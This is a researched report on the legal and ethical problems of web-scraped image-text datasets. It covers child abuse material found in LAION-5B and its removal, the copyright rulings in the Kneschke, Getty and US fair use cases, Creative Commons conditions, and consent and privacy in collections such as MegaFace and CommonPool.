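In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) describes many hundreds of images already known to child-protection organisations, and many new ones that outside parties then verified. The researchers matched digital fingerprints of the images against official databases and did not view the abuse content (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They reported the links so that the material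 could be removed.

The reported numbers differ because some count suspected cases and others count confirmed ones. 404 Media gives 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, or about one in every 5.8 million links in the collection. Even this few links are serious, because anyone who downloaded the whole collection would probably have received illegal images, and each copy harms the child again.

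LAION withdrew the collection on December 19, 2023, and urged anyone with a copy to delete or clean it. The organisation complains in its account of the cleaned release (LAION, 2024) that it learned of the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. 404 Media reports that LAION's leaders had discussed the risk of collecting such material well before then.

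On August 30, 2024, LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It had worked with the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and Stanford, and used their lists of known material so that its staff never had to open a suspected link. LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had found. It also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might reveal private information about children. A stricter version also leaves out most adult sexual material.

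LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then, but it is an upper bound only on material the organisations already knew about. Thiel's new finds show that the lists were incomplete in 2023, and no list can include an image that nobody has reported. LAION concluded that automated filters alone are not reliable enough and advised other developers to use such lists. Hong and colleagues warn that CommonPool, which relied on similar classifiers, can't be assumed to be free of abuse images either.

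### What became of the models

Cleaning the links did not change models already trained on the first version. Thiel praised LAION's improvements in August 2024 but called for the withdrawal of "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The same week, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Runway called this the planned retirement of an old model, but child-safety experts whose account appears in the AI Incident Database believe their questions to the companies prompted it.

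The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In November 2024, the child-safety organisation Thorn reported in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024) that people were still using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and models derived from it to make abuse material.

Fortune (2023) reported that Google decided in 2022 not to release its first Imagen model after an audit of its LAION training data found pornography, slurs and stereotypes. Fortune also reported that OpenAI said it did not use LAION. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) notes that models whose developers disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B still have millions of users.

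The Internet Watch Foundation identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). These counts don't show which models made the images, or whether abuse images in the training data played any part. Researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, concluded in July 2026 that even removing all pictures of children from training data gives only limited protection against misuse, according to pressetext's *Datensatzfilterung taugt nicht gegen CSAM*.

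It is also unclear how many current models were trained on the withdrawn version. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that developers have become cautious about disclosing their training data, so it is hard to tell how much today's image generators depend on LAION.

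## Copyright and licences

Almost all of the billions of pictures in a web collection are under copyright. Copyright in a photo arises when someone takes it, without registration or a notice, and a developer who downloads the photo makes a copy. Copying is lawful if the owner has permitted it, for example through a Creative Commons licence, or if the law makes an exception. The EU has a specific exception for data mining, while the United States relies on the general doctrine of fair use. Courts have started applying both to AI training, but by early December 2026 neither the EU's highest court nor the US Supreme Court had decided whether developers may train on users' photos.

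### Who owns the photo, the words and the collection

Suppose the owner of the dog on the sofa posts the picture on Instagram with the caption "lazy Sunday" and the tag #dog. Whoever took the photo owns the copyright in it. Under EU law, a photo has copyright only if it reflects its maker's own creative choices, a condition that is easy to meet. German law protects even plain snapshots, for 50 years.

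Tags and captions have much less copyright protection than images. The US Copyright Office doesn't register single words or short phrases, which rules out nearly all tags. The EU sets no minimum length for protected text, and its Court of Justice decided in 2009 that even an eleven-word extract can qualify if it expresses the author's own creativity. A travel story under a Flickr photo may therefore have its own copyright. If one person took the photo and another wrote the story, the image and text would then have separate copyright owners. In practice, the lawsuits over image generators have been about the images.

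A user who posts a photo on Instagram keeps the copyright and gives the company a non-exclusive licence to use the photo. Whether such a licence covers AI training depends on the platform's terms and on privacy law, but it applies only to the platform and anyone the platform sublicenses. Someone who collects the same photo with a web crawler has no agreement with the user.

The maker of a collection can have rights too, since the EU protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble. LAION released its links and texts under a Creative Commons licence but stated that the images remained under their own copyright. A developer therefore cannot determine the rights in the photos from the licence on a dataset's download page.

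### When the person who posts doesn't own the photo

People who post pictures on Pinterest have often never met the photographer, because they "pin" pictures they find on other sites. A ruling by the Hamburg Regional Court on September 17, 2026, shows that they may have little right to do so. *LG Hamburg* (Albrecht, 2026) quotes the court's reasons at length. A company had pinned a photo to its Pinterest board, with a link to a copy that a magazine had posted. The photographer had not put the picture on Pinterest and had given neither the magazine nor an architecture firm the right to use it on social media or pass it on.

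The court held that pinning the photo made it available to the public, which required the photographer's permission. Because the company acted for profit, the court presumed it knew the linked copy was unlawful. The photographer won on every claim, including damages.

That presumption doesn't apply to someone who collects kitchen ideas for fun, so a private user is less likely to be liable. But the private user doesn't own the photo either, and can't validly license it to Pinterest or anyone else. Many LAION-5B pairs come from Pinterest, and in an unknown share of them the words and the picture belong to different people. The picture's owner may not know that it is there.

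Flickr has the same problem on a smaller scale. Anyone can upload another person's photo and mark it as Creative Commons. This happens often enough that volunteers at Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's image library, have a name for it, "Flickrwashing". Such a licence doesn't bind the real photographer, even if a developer relied on it in good faith.

### Creative Commons conditions

A Creative Commons licence gives everyone permission in advance to use a work, on conditions that the owner picks from a short list. All six standard licences require users to credit the author (attribution). The owner can also forbid commercial use (non-commercial) or the sharing of altered versions (no derivatives), or require that altered versions carry the same licence (share-alike). In YFCC100M, 31.8 percent of the items allow commercial use, and 17.3 percent require nothing but attribution. A company that wanted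 to respect every condition would have to exclude more than two thirds of the collection.

The licence conditions matter only where a developer needs permission, because the licences expressly don't restrict fair use or other legal exceptions. If a court decides that an exception covers training, the developer may use a photo commercially even if it is licensed only for non-commercial use, just as it may use one with all rights reserved. Where no exception applies, each condition raises a different problem.

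Attribution is easy when a dataset's records name every uploader, as YFCC100M's do. A list of all the names would take up about as much space as a few pictures. LAION's records often contain no name. Attribution is harder for a model's output because nobody can say which photos contributed to a particular generated picture, so the most a developer can do is credit everyone whose photos were in the training data.

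The non-commercial condition depends on how a photo is used, not on who uses it. A university can train a model for research, but if a company then builds a product on the model, it's unclear whether the earlier training still counts as non-commercial. Creative Commons, which writes the licences, says in its 2025 guidance on AI training that where the condition applies, every stage has to be non-commercial, from copying the photos to sharing the finished model.

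No-derivatives and share-alike conditions affect the release of a trained model only if the model counts as an altered version of the photos it was trained on. If it does, a developer can't release a model trained on no-derivatives photos. Share-alike licences could also conflict with each other, because some allow commercial use and others forbid it. A model trained on photos under both kinds of share-alike licence would have to carry two incompatible licences.

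Users also can't revoke a licence. Someone who changed a Flickr photo to "all rights reserved" in 2015 stopped offering it to new people under the old licence, but anyone who already had a copy from YFCC100M could keep using it under that licence.

### Creative Commons and CC signals

Most people who chose Creative Commons licences on Flickr before 2014 were thinking of blogs, school projects and perhaps Wikipedia. Creative Commons accepts that the licences permit AI training when developers meet the conditions. It has been reluctant to add a "no AI" condition, which would restrict reuse that the organisation exists to encourage. It also maintains that its licences do not by themselves opt a work out of data mining under EU law.

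In June 2025, Creative Commons proposed a system called CC signals, separate from its licences. The keeper of a collection, such as an archive or a website, would attach a machine-readable statement of what it expects from AI developers in return for using the material. Under all four proposed signals, the keeper would ask for credit. The first covers credit alone, and each of the others adds one further request: a contribution to the keeper, a contribution to the wider community that maintains open material, or a commitment to keep the resulting AI system open.

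The signals rely mainly on social pressure, since they can't create a right to payment where the law allows copying without permission. They are also designed for whoever manages a collection, so a single Flickr user would depend on Flickr to adopt them.

### Kneschke v LAION

The most important European case about image-text pairs concerns a photo that Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, offered through a picture agency. In the second half of 2021, LAION took the photo's link from an existing list, downloaded the agency's preview image, and used software to check whether the description matched the image. It did, so LAION added the link and description to LAION-5B. Kneschke's claim concerns the download, and he asked for an injunction, according to the Federal Court of Justice's press release, which appears in English in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training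 Copyright Case* (2026).

LAION relied on two text and data mining exceptions, which permit copying for automated analysis. Germany adopted both from a 2019 EU directive. The general exception is open to anyone with lawful access to a work, including companies, unless the rights holder has opted out. For works online, the opt-out must be machine-readable. The research exception covers non-commercial research organisations, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

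According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the agency's website prohibited automated programs, indexing, scraping and caching. The prohibition was written in ordinary English and also appeared in the site's source code, but it didn't mention text or data mining.

Two Hamburg courts ruled for LAION, but for partly different reasons. The law firm Bird & Bird compares those reasons in *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

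| Question | Regional court, September 2024 | Appeal court, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exception apply? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the general exception apply? | Left open, probably not | Yes |
| Was the plain-language opt-out valid? | Probably | No, not in 2021 |

The appeal court found that comparing a picture with its description legally counts as mining because it produces information about whether the two match. The similarity filter that selects which users' captions a model learns from therefore also made the copying lawful in this case.

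*KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's summary of its own decision, explains that the court accepted that Kneschke could rely on the agency's opt-out statement. But he had not shown that software in 2021 could reliably find and interpret such a passage. The court rejected his argument that someone could easily have programmed a tool to do so, because he had raised it too late. heise's *AI Training* quotes the judges as saying that a program that can compare pictures with descriptions can't necessarily evaluate long terms of use.

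This part of the ruling may not help developers for long, because the court tied the standard to the technology available at the time of the download, and a language model can now easily read "no bots". Bird & Bird conclude that the same sentence could be a valid opt-out today. A developer generally has to prove that there was no opt-out, but if there was one, the rights holder has to prove that machines could read it.

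Under EU law, an exception must also pass the three-step test. It may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Kneschke argued that models trained on the collection might compete with him. The appeal court considered this risk too abstract to count against preparing a dataset, which by itself takes no sales from a photographer. The court also noted that owners can protect themselves by opting out. This protects people less when they post on another company's website, since only the company can change the site's instructions to crawlers.

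The research exception would have protected LAION even if the opt-out had been valid. The court treated compiling and filtering the collection as applied research. Kneschke pointed out that some members of LAION worked for companies such as Google and Stability AI, and that LAION had received computing power from outside. The court found this insufficient because he hadn't shown that any company had a decisive influence over LAION. Commercial developers could also use the collection, but the court regarded this as a normal result of publishing research openly. Photographers receive no payment under either exception.

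The ruling doesn't give those developers the same protection. LAION-5B consists of links, so a company that wants to train on it has to download the pictures again. The company can't use the research exception to justify these new copies. It needs the general exception, which doesn't cover pictures whose rights holders have opted out.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on September 3, 2026. According to AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026), the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy in the legal sense and stressed that the case was only about making the dataset. Kneschke's lawyer argued that data mining means analysing large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example of data mining. Koch said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive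 to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a final decision for a long time. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) reports that the Federal Court will announce its decision on December 17, 2026.

### From the dataset to the model

Lawyers disagree about how far the Hamburg ruling applies to training. Bird & Bird read it as extending the general exception to the training of generative AI, partly because the judges referred to the EU's AI Act, which was written on the assumption that the exception applies to developers of general-purpose models. The Federal Court summarises the ruling more narrowly, reporting that the comparison of picture and text was already mining, so it didn't matter whether later training would qualify.

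In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. According to the summary published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the state of Bavaria's legal database, the general exception covers copies made while assembling training data but not copies made in training the model, which do more than prepare for an analysis. The judgment is under appeal.

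Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, has since taken a position more favourable to developers in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3. The case concerns a Hungarian publisher's news articles and Google's Gemini chatbot. Szpunar accepts that training involves copying protected works. But he finds that the three-step test doesn't require a different reading of the mining exception, because the copying neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor unreasonably harms rights holders. The opinion doesn't bind the court, and the judges may not answer the questions about training, which Szpunar considers hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles.

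### Getty Images v Stability AI

A British case raised the separate question of whether a trained model contains copies of its training pictures. Getty Images, a large photo agency, sued Stability AI in London in 2023 over the training of Stable Diffusion. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. The remaining copyright claim was that the model itself was an "infringing copy", which nobody may import into the country without permission.

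The High Court rejected Getty's copyright claim over Stable Diffusion in November 2025. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of model weights, could be an infringing copy, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce the photos. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over early versions that had produced pictures with its watermark. It took the copyright claim to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The appeal will leave much unresolved, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* suggests. Getty withdrew its claim about training, so the judges can't use this case to decide whether training in Britain would be lawful.

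Munich judges took the opposite view of what a model contains when they ruled in 2026 against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to an MP3 or JPEG file, which also loses some detail but is still a copy, and relied on the fact that users could retrieve the original songs from it.

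The two decisions may be easier to reconcile for users' photos than for famous songs. Image generators mostly memorise repeated pictures, so a snapshot that appears once in the training data would be hard to find in the model, even on the Munich court's reasoning. A much-copied stock photo might be easier to find. Whether a model contains copies of photos also matters for Creative Commons licences, because a model that does is much more likely to count as an altered version of them.

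### Fair use in the United States

American copyright law has no specific exception for data mining, so judges decide case by case whether a use is fair. They consider four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on its market. Developers usually copy whole photos, so the arguments are mostly about purpose and market.

AI companies argue that training turns photos into something new, a model that has learned general patterns and rarely reproduces any one photo. They cite earlier rulings that let search engines copy pictures for thumbnails and let Google scan millions of books for its search service. The image companies Midjourney and Runway support OpenAI and Microsoft on fair use in the large New York case over books and news articles, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases*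 (2026).

The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, opposes them in the same case. It argues that training has no transformative purpose and that such a purpose wouldn't settle the matter anyway, particularly since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation. It distinguishes the search engine cases from AI training and points out that developers can already buy licences for training data, so taking the work for free deprives owners of income.

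In June 2025, two judges in California disagreed about whether training AI models on books harms the market for those books. One compared training to teaching schoolchildren to write and saw no harm that copyright law should prevent, though he did not excuse the developer, Anthropic, for keeping a library of pirated books. The other ruled for Meta only because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence, and he thought that training could often be unlawful if it led to a flood of machine-made works.

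The first appeals ruling on AI training, issued on September 29, 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search engine. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the judges in Philadelphia rejected Ross's fair use defence. They also held that copyright protected the summaries, which Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises as a mistake and a disservice to fair use. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI.

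The strength of a copyright claim over photos may depend largely on who took them and what the model does. A stock photographer can argue that an image generator competes for the same customers, as Ross competed with Westlaw. The argument is weaker against CLIP, which sorts pictures but doesn't make them, and weaker still for someone who posted a personal photo they never meant to sell. That person would also have to register the photo before suing over it in the United States, and few hobby photographers register their work.

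### The American image cases

No American court has yet decided whether training an image generator on other people's pictures is fair use. In the oldest class action, artists are suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, ruling only that the claims would be valid if the alleged facts were true. The hearing that could test those facts is now set for September 29, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026).

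EVOX Productions, which photographs cars, alleges that Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt used about 104,000 of its pictures. In October 2026, all three asked the court to dismiss the suit. *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (PayAuthors, 2026) summarises their arguments that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that the generated pictures share only a photographic "look" with the originals. The reports of these motions don't include a ruling.

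Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* describes a dispute over whether the studios may also accuse the company of deliberately promoting infringement by its users.

In a suit more closely related to captions and credits, a 3D artist alleged that Meta had removed copyright information from art used for AI training. A California judge dismissed the complaint but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*. So far, courts in these image cases have decided only which claims may continue.

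### Models trained on openly licensed photos

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by training only on photos whose owners have permitted it. Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues tested how well this works in *CommonCanvas* (2023). They collected about 70 million Creative Commons photos, less than 3 percent of the number in the English part of LAION-5B, and trained image generators with the same general design as Stable Diffusion 2.

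In one study, researchers used the captioning model BLIP-2 to describe every photo in a set from Flickr, because users' titles and tags were too sparse to train image generators. They trained some models only on photos licensed for commercial use and others on a larger set that included photos licensed only for non-commercial use. Human raters judged the largest model about as good as Stable Diffusion 2. The smaller models did worse, and the weakest results included faces, general photography and paintings.

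The result suggests that the number of open photos is not the main obstacle. But the model that matched Stable Diffusion 2 had a larger network and was trained partly on photos licensed only for non-commercial use, so a company that needs commercial rights can't expect the same quality from the same method. Stable Diffusion 2 also dates from 2022, so the comparison doesn't show how far an openly licensed model would fall behind the best generators of 2026.

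Machine-written captions also reintroduce some of the material that the photo licences were meant to avoid. CommonCanvas trains on openly licensed photos, but their captions come from BLIP-2, which learned partly from unlicensed web pictures and their alt text, including part of LAION-400M.

Developers who don't sort photos by licence can train on many more of them. The i1 image generator was trained on nearly all of YFCC100M's photos, most of which must have carried a non-commercial condition. PD12M, by contrast, contains about 12 million pictures that are in the public domain or whose owners have given up their rights, so developers have no licence conditions to interpret. Many of these pictures come from museums and archives, so a model trained on them gets fewer examples of the everyday scenes that people photograph and post themselves.

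## Consent of uploaders and of the people in the photos

A copyright licence sets out what others may do with a photo, but it doesn't show whether the people in the photo agreed to that use. An uncle who posts his pictures of a family reunion on Flickr owns the copyright and can choose a Creative Commons licence, but he can't consent for everyone at the reunion. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 New York Times investigation republished by IGPA, a University of Illinois institute, describes a 15-year-old in Las Vegas who learned from reporters that a face-recognition collection contained pictures of him as a toddler. The pictures came from his uncle's Flickr album.

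Researchers have often confused the uploader's permission with the consent of the people pictured. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that people who build face collections frequently treat a Creative Commons licence as settling copyright, consent and ethics, although the licences don't cover the privacy of the people pictured. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) says that informed consent must come before the pictures are used, so offering to delete them afterwards is no substitute. It cites three older face collections whose makers asked everyone pictured for consent under stated terms of use.

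### Does public posting imply consent?

The argument for implied consent starts with the uploader's choice to make photos public. Flickr and Instagram let people keep photos private, and those who make them public know that strangers and search engines can see and copy them. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Illinois whose photos reporters found in the same collection, told them that anyone who posts information publicly online should expect others to scrape it. When they asked about the people in the photos, he laughed and said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

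Some researchers still justify collecting photos without consent on the grounds that the posts are public. *So-Fake* (2025), a benchmark for detecting forged images on social media, includes real pictures taken from public posts without asking the people in them. The researchers explained that they had used only public content and had no contact with the account holders. They removed sensitive material and let people request the removal of a picture and any altered versions of it.

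The main reply draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* applies to web collections. On this view, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting where it was shared. A parent who posts a birthday picture for relatives may reasonably object when a company measures the child's face. The picture was also partly protected because it was hard to find among millions of others, and a searchable collection removes that protection.

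The theory doesn't specify exactly which uses break the norms of a setting. Using the reunion album to teach a model what a picnic table looks like seems much less intrusive than using it to identify the guests. Expectations also change. Someone who posts a selfie today has probably heard of AI training, while someone who joined Flickr in 2005 could hardly have foreseen it. But knowing about a practice isn't the same as agreeing to it. If it were, any practice would become acceptable once enough people had heard of it. Implied consent is most plausible for adults who recently posted pictures of themselves, and least plausible for children and bystanders in old photos.

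### MegaFace

Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, the collection that included the boy from Las Vegas, from YFCC100M in 2015. Harvey's *MegaFace* (2021) counts 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people in 3.3 million photos, all from 48,383 Flickr accounts. That is about 14 people per account, so even if every uploader had knowingly agreed, most of the people pictured would not have. Uploaders had forbidden commercial use of 69 percent of the photos.

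Children's faces were particularly useful because face-recognition systems performed poorly on young people and Flickr had many family pictures. The university asked people who downloaded MegaFace to use it only for non-commercial research and education. More than 100 organisations took part in its face-recognition contest, including Google and the Chinese company SenseTime, whose technology has been used to monitor Uighurs in China. SenseTime said its researchers had used MegaFace only for academic purposes.

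Yahoo released YFCC100M without notifying Flickr users. Its team distributed links instead of pictures, so that a photo would disappear from the collection if its owner deleted it or made it private. But the University of Washington team downloaded the photos and passed on copies, and reporters found a security flaw that left some Flickr photos accessible after their owners had made them private.

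To respect the Creative Commons licences, MegaFace's makers had given each photo a number that led back to the photographer's Flickr account. In 2019 the Times reporters used these numbers to trace photographers and families, which is largely how the people affected found out that their photos had been used. One photographer, Nick Alt, had chosen Flickr because it let him forbid commercial use of his photos, and said he would never have allowed their use in machine learning. Chloe Papa, whose mother had posted childhood pictures of her, said that researchers should have asked first.

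The university stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020. By then other researchers had used it to build other collections, including MegaAge for estimating ages and TinyFace for recognising faces in low-resolution pictures. In 2021 Harvey's project Exposing.ai launched a search tool that lets Flickr users check whether their photos are in such collections. People who appear only in other users' photos have to know whose account to search for.

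### IBM's Diversity in Faces

IBM released Diversity in Faces in 2019 to help correct the imbalance in earlier collections, where most faces were male and light-skinned. It consists of about a million face images from YFCC100M, with annotations such as facial measurements and skin tone. Harvey's *IBM Diversity in Faces* reports that IBM downloaded only photos with a Creative Commons licence, so users who had chosen to let others reuse their photos were more likely to end up in the collection. The ten most common user tags in a sample included "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends".

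NBC News revealed in March 2019 that IBM's pictures came from Flickr. IBM replied that the project was for research and would make face recognition more accurate, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). The photographer Greg Peverill-Conti had taken more than 700 of the pictures. ITPro's *IBM used Flickr photos to train image recognition tech without user consent* quotes him as saying that none of the people he had photographed had any idea their pictures were being used this way.

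IBM said that people could have their pictures removed, but NBC found this almost impossible in practice, according to an article from Santa Clara University. Photographers had to email IBM links to the photos, but IBM hadn't published a list of the photos it had used. A wedding guest who appeared in a photo, for example, would first have had to find out which photographer's account it came from.

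IBM's aim of making face recognition fairer has some weight, because more accurate systems would have benefited darker-skinned people. But IBM measured people's faces for the collection without asking them, and better accuracy also makes face recognition more useful for surveillance.

### How the biometric lawsuits ended

Most Americans in these collections had little legal recourse. The main exception was Illinois, whose Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 forbids private companies from collecting scans of people's face geometry without their consent. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Times reporters estimated that MegaFace included between 6,000 and 13,000 people from Illinois, and lawyers told them that the companies' combined liability could exceed a billion dollars. The University of Washington argued that the law didn't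 apply to it because it is a public institution.

The lawsuits over Diversity in Faces produced nothing on that scale. Two Illinois residents, Steve Vance and Tim Janecyk, had posted photos on Flickr, including some of themselves. They and other plaintiffs began suing companies in 2020.

| Company | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| IBM | Both sides agreed to dismiss it |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to dismiss it |
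| Amazon | Amazon won in October 2022 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft won in October 2022 |
| Google | Settlement in October 2025, terms undisclosed |

IBM argued that the law excludes photographs, but the judge was not persuaded, according to Biometric Update. The exclusion therefore didn't prevent claims over face measurements that software took from photos.

Amazon and Microsoft won because the Illinois law doesn't apply to conduct outside the state, and the judge found that the relevant events hadn't happened mainly in Illinois (Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits*). Both companies had downloaded the collection to see whether it would improve their products and then decided against using it (Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022)). Because they didn't use it, the claim that they had profited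 unfairly from the plaintiffs' faces also failed, according to Inside Privacy.

A court dismissed the Google case in March 2024, also on geographical grounds, but allowed part of an amended complaint in December, according to CADE's *Google settles biometric privacy lawsuit over facial recognition dataset*. The case was settled before trial. None of these cases produced a final judgment on whether a company may analyse faces in public Flickr photos without consent.

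People who appear in other users' photos have had even less success. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit by Illinois users over its automatic face tagging. But Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit upholds Meta's victory over privacy claims* reports that people without Facebook accounts, whose faces it had analysed in their friends' photos, lost a similar case on appeal. The judges reasoned that Facebook's "face signatures" couldn't identify these people, so the law didn't apply.

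### Children's photos in LAION-5B

Alt text and captions can reveal more about a child than the picture does. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported in June that it had found personal photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. PetaPixel's *Brazilian Children’s Photos and Personal Details Found in AI Training Data Set* (2024) puts the number at more than 170, from ten states and dating from the mid-1990s to 2023. One photo showed a two-year-old girl with her newborn sister, and its caption gave both girls' names and the hospital where the baby was born. Children or their relatives had posted some of the photos on social media.

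A month later, Human Rights Watch reported finding 190 photos of children from all of Australia's states and territories. One photo's caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool in Perth. This information didn't seem to appear anywhere else online. In other cases the child's name was in the link to the image, so deleting the caption would not have removed it.

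The investigators reviewed less than 0.0001 percent of LAION-5B, or fewer than 5,850 pairs. Their counts are therefore a minimum for the number of such photos in the whole collection.

LAION agreed to remove the photos, and Human Rights Watch confirmed in September 2024 that LAION had removed some of them. But LAION disputed that models could reproduce personal data exactly, and said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking photos off the internet. It had similarly told someone who found their own medical records through LAION-5B that the website hosting the images was responsible. Removing the original stops new downloads from that address but doesn't affect copies on other sites or in training sets.

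Replacing a caption that names the child and the hospital with a machine-written one, such as "a girl holding a baby", would protect the family by removing those names. The same loss of names makes synthetic captions worse for recognising birds and landmarks.

### Personal data in CommonPool

LAION-5B had no systematic protection for faces, whereas CommonPool's download software blurs them by default. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues tested how well such measures work. In April 2025 they downloaded a random 12.8 million of CommonPool's 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They used one program to read text inside the images and another to flag names, addresses and identity numbers. The second program raised many false alarms, so they checked the flagged examples by eye and counted only those they could confirm.

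Researchers found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, as well as 142 image-caption pairs that linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation. One of these captions named a high-school student at a queer event. The student had given the picture to a news site for an interview, but had not consented to its use as training data.

The most careful count is of résumés. A keyword search found 3,634 downloadable images, of which 805 showed legible résumés or cover letters that were not obviously fake. The researchers then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as job title, city and university. They confirmed 168 matches, which suggests that the full collection contains between 136,000 and 200,000 such documents. Some included a home address or a criminal record, and others gave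 the birth dates of the applicant's children or the phone numbers of referees, who had probably never agreed to publication.

To test the face blurring, the researchers ran Amazon's face-detection software on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where CommonPool's own software had found none. Hand-checking showed that 854 of these contained real human faces, and the rest were drawings or errors. Scaled up, this gives

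(854 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million

images with unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces were very small, under 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. But 52 of the 854 images came with a name, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. Users can also turn the blurring off.

The metadata a camera saves with a photo can also reveal personal information. About 102,000 of the downloaded images had a location field in their metadata. In a sample of 5,000 of these, 28.6 percent had exact coordinates, and about 6 percent of those also included someone's full name. Many people don't know their photos contain such data when they post them.

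### What privacy law requires

The legal significance of a photo already being public varies by jurisdiction. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers public photos of identifiable people, so anyone who uses them needs a legal basis. In practice, developers who haven't asked for consent rely on "legitimate interests", which requires weighing their interests against those of the people affected. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data such as health or religion. One exception covers information that people have clearly made public themselves, but not information published by someone else, such as a newspaper or a relative.

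California and Oregon exempt publicly available information from their privacy laws. To use this exemption, a company must have a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made the information public, and Hong and colleagues argue that a crawler collecting billions of files can't have one. They acknowledge that some of CommonPool, such as material from news sites, probably qualifies. Their argument is therefore stronger against exempting the whole collection than against exempting any particular picture.

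Their analysis of children's data in Oregon is also open to dispute. The state requires consent for processing data about a child under 13, and they read this requirement as covering data from public websites. A company could reply that information that counts as publicly available isn't personal data under the Oregon law. They cite no court decision that settles the point.

Whether these laws apply also depends on who uses the data. California's covers only businesses above a certain size, so it probably didn't apply to the academics who compiled CommonPool, but it would apply to a large company that trained on it. Individuals can ask such a company to delete their data, if they know that the company has it. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool, offers a tool for finding and removing one's own data, but it doesn't remove copies that others have already downloaded. Hong and colleagues therefore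 propose changing the law so that scraped data counts as public only if a developer can show that the person intended unrestricted reuse.

### Platform terms and the opt-out

Since May 27, 2025, Meta has trained its AI on public posts by adult users in Europe, whom it notified by email or in its apps (Mondaq). Meta says it wants its AI to reflect Europe's languages and cultures (Freshfields, *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training*, 2025). Users were included by default. They had until May 27 to object before training began (Taylor Wessing, 2025).

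A consumer organisation in North Rhine-Westphalia tried to stop Meta's training, but the Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected its application on May 23. After a preliminary review, the judges found no violation of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms combine personal data (Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*). They accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and didn't need users' consent. A court in Schleswig rejected a similar application that August because it wasn't urgent. Both were fast-track proceedings, so neither court gave a final answer.

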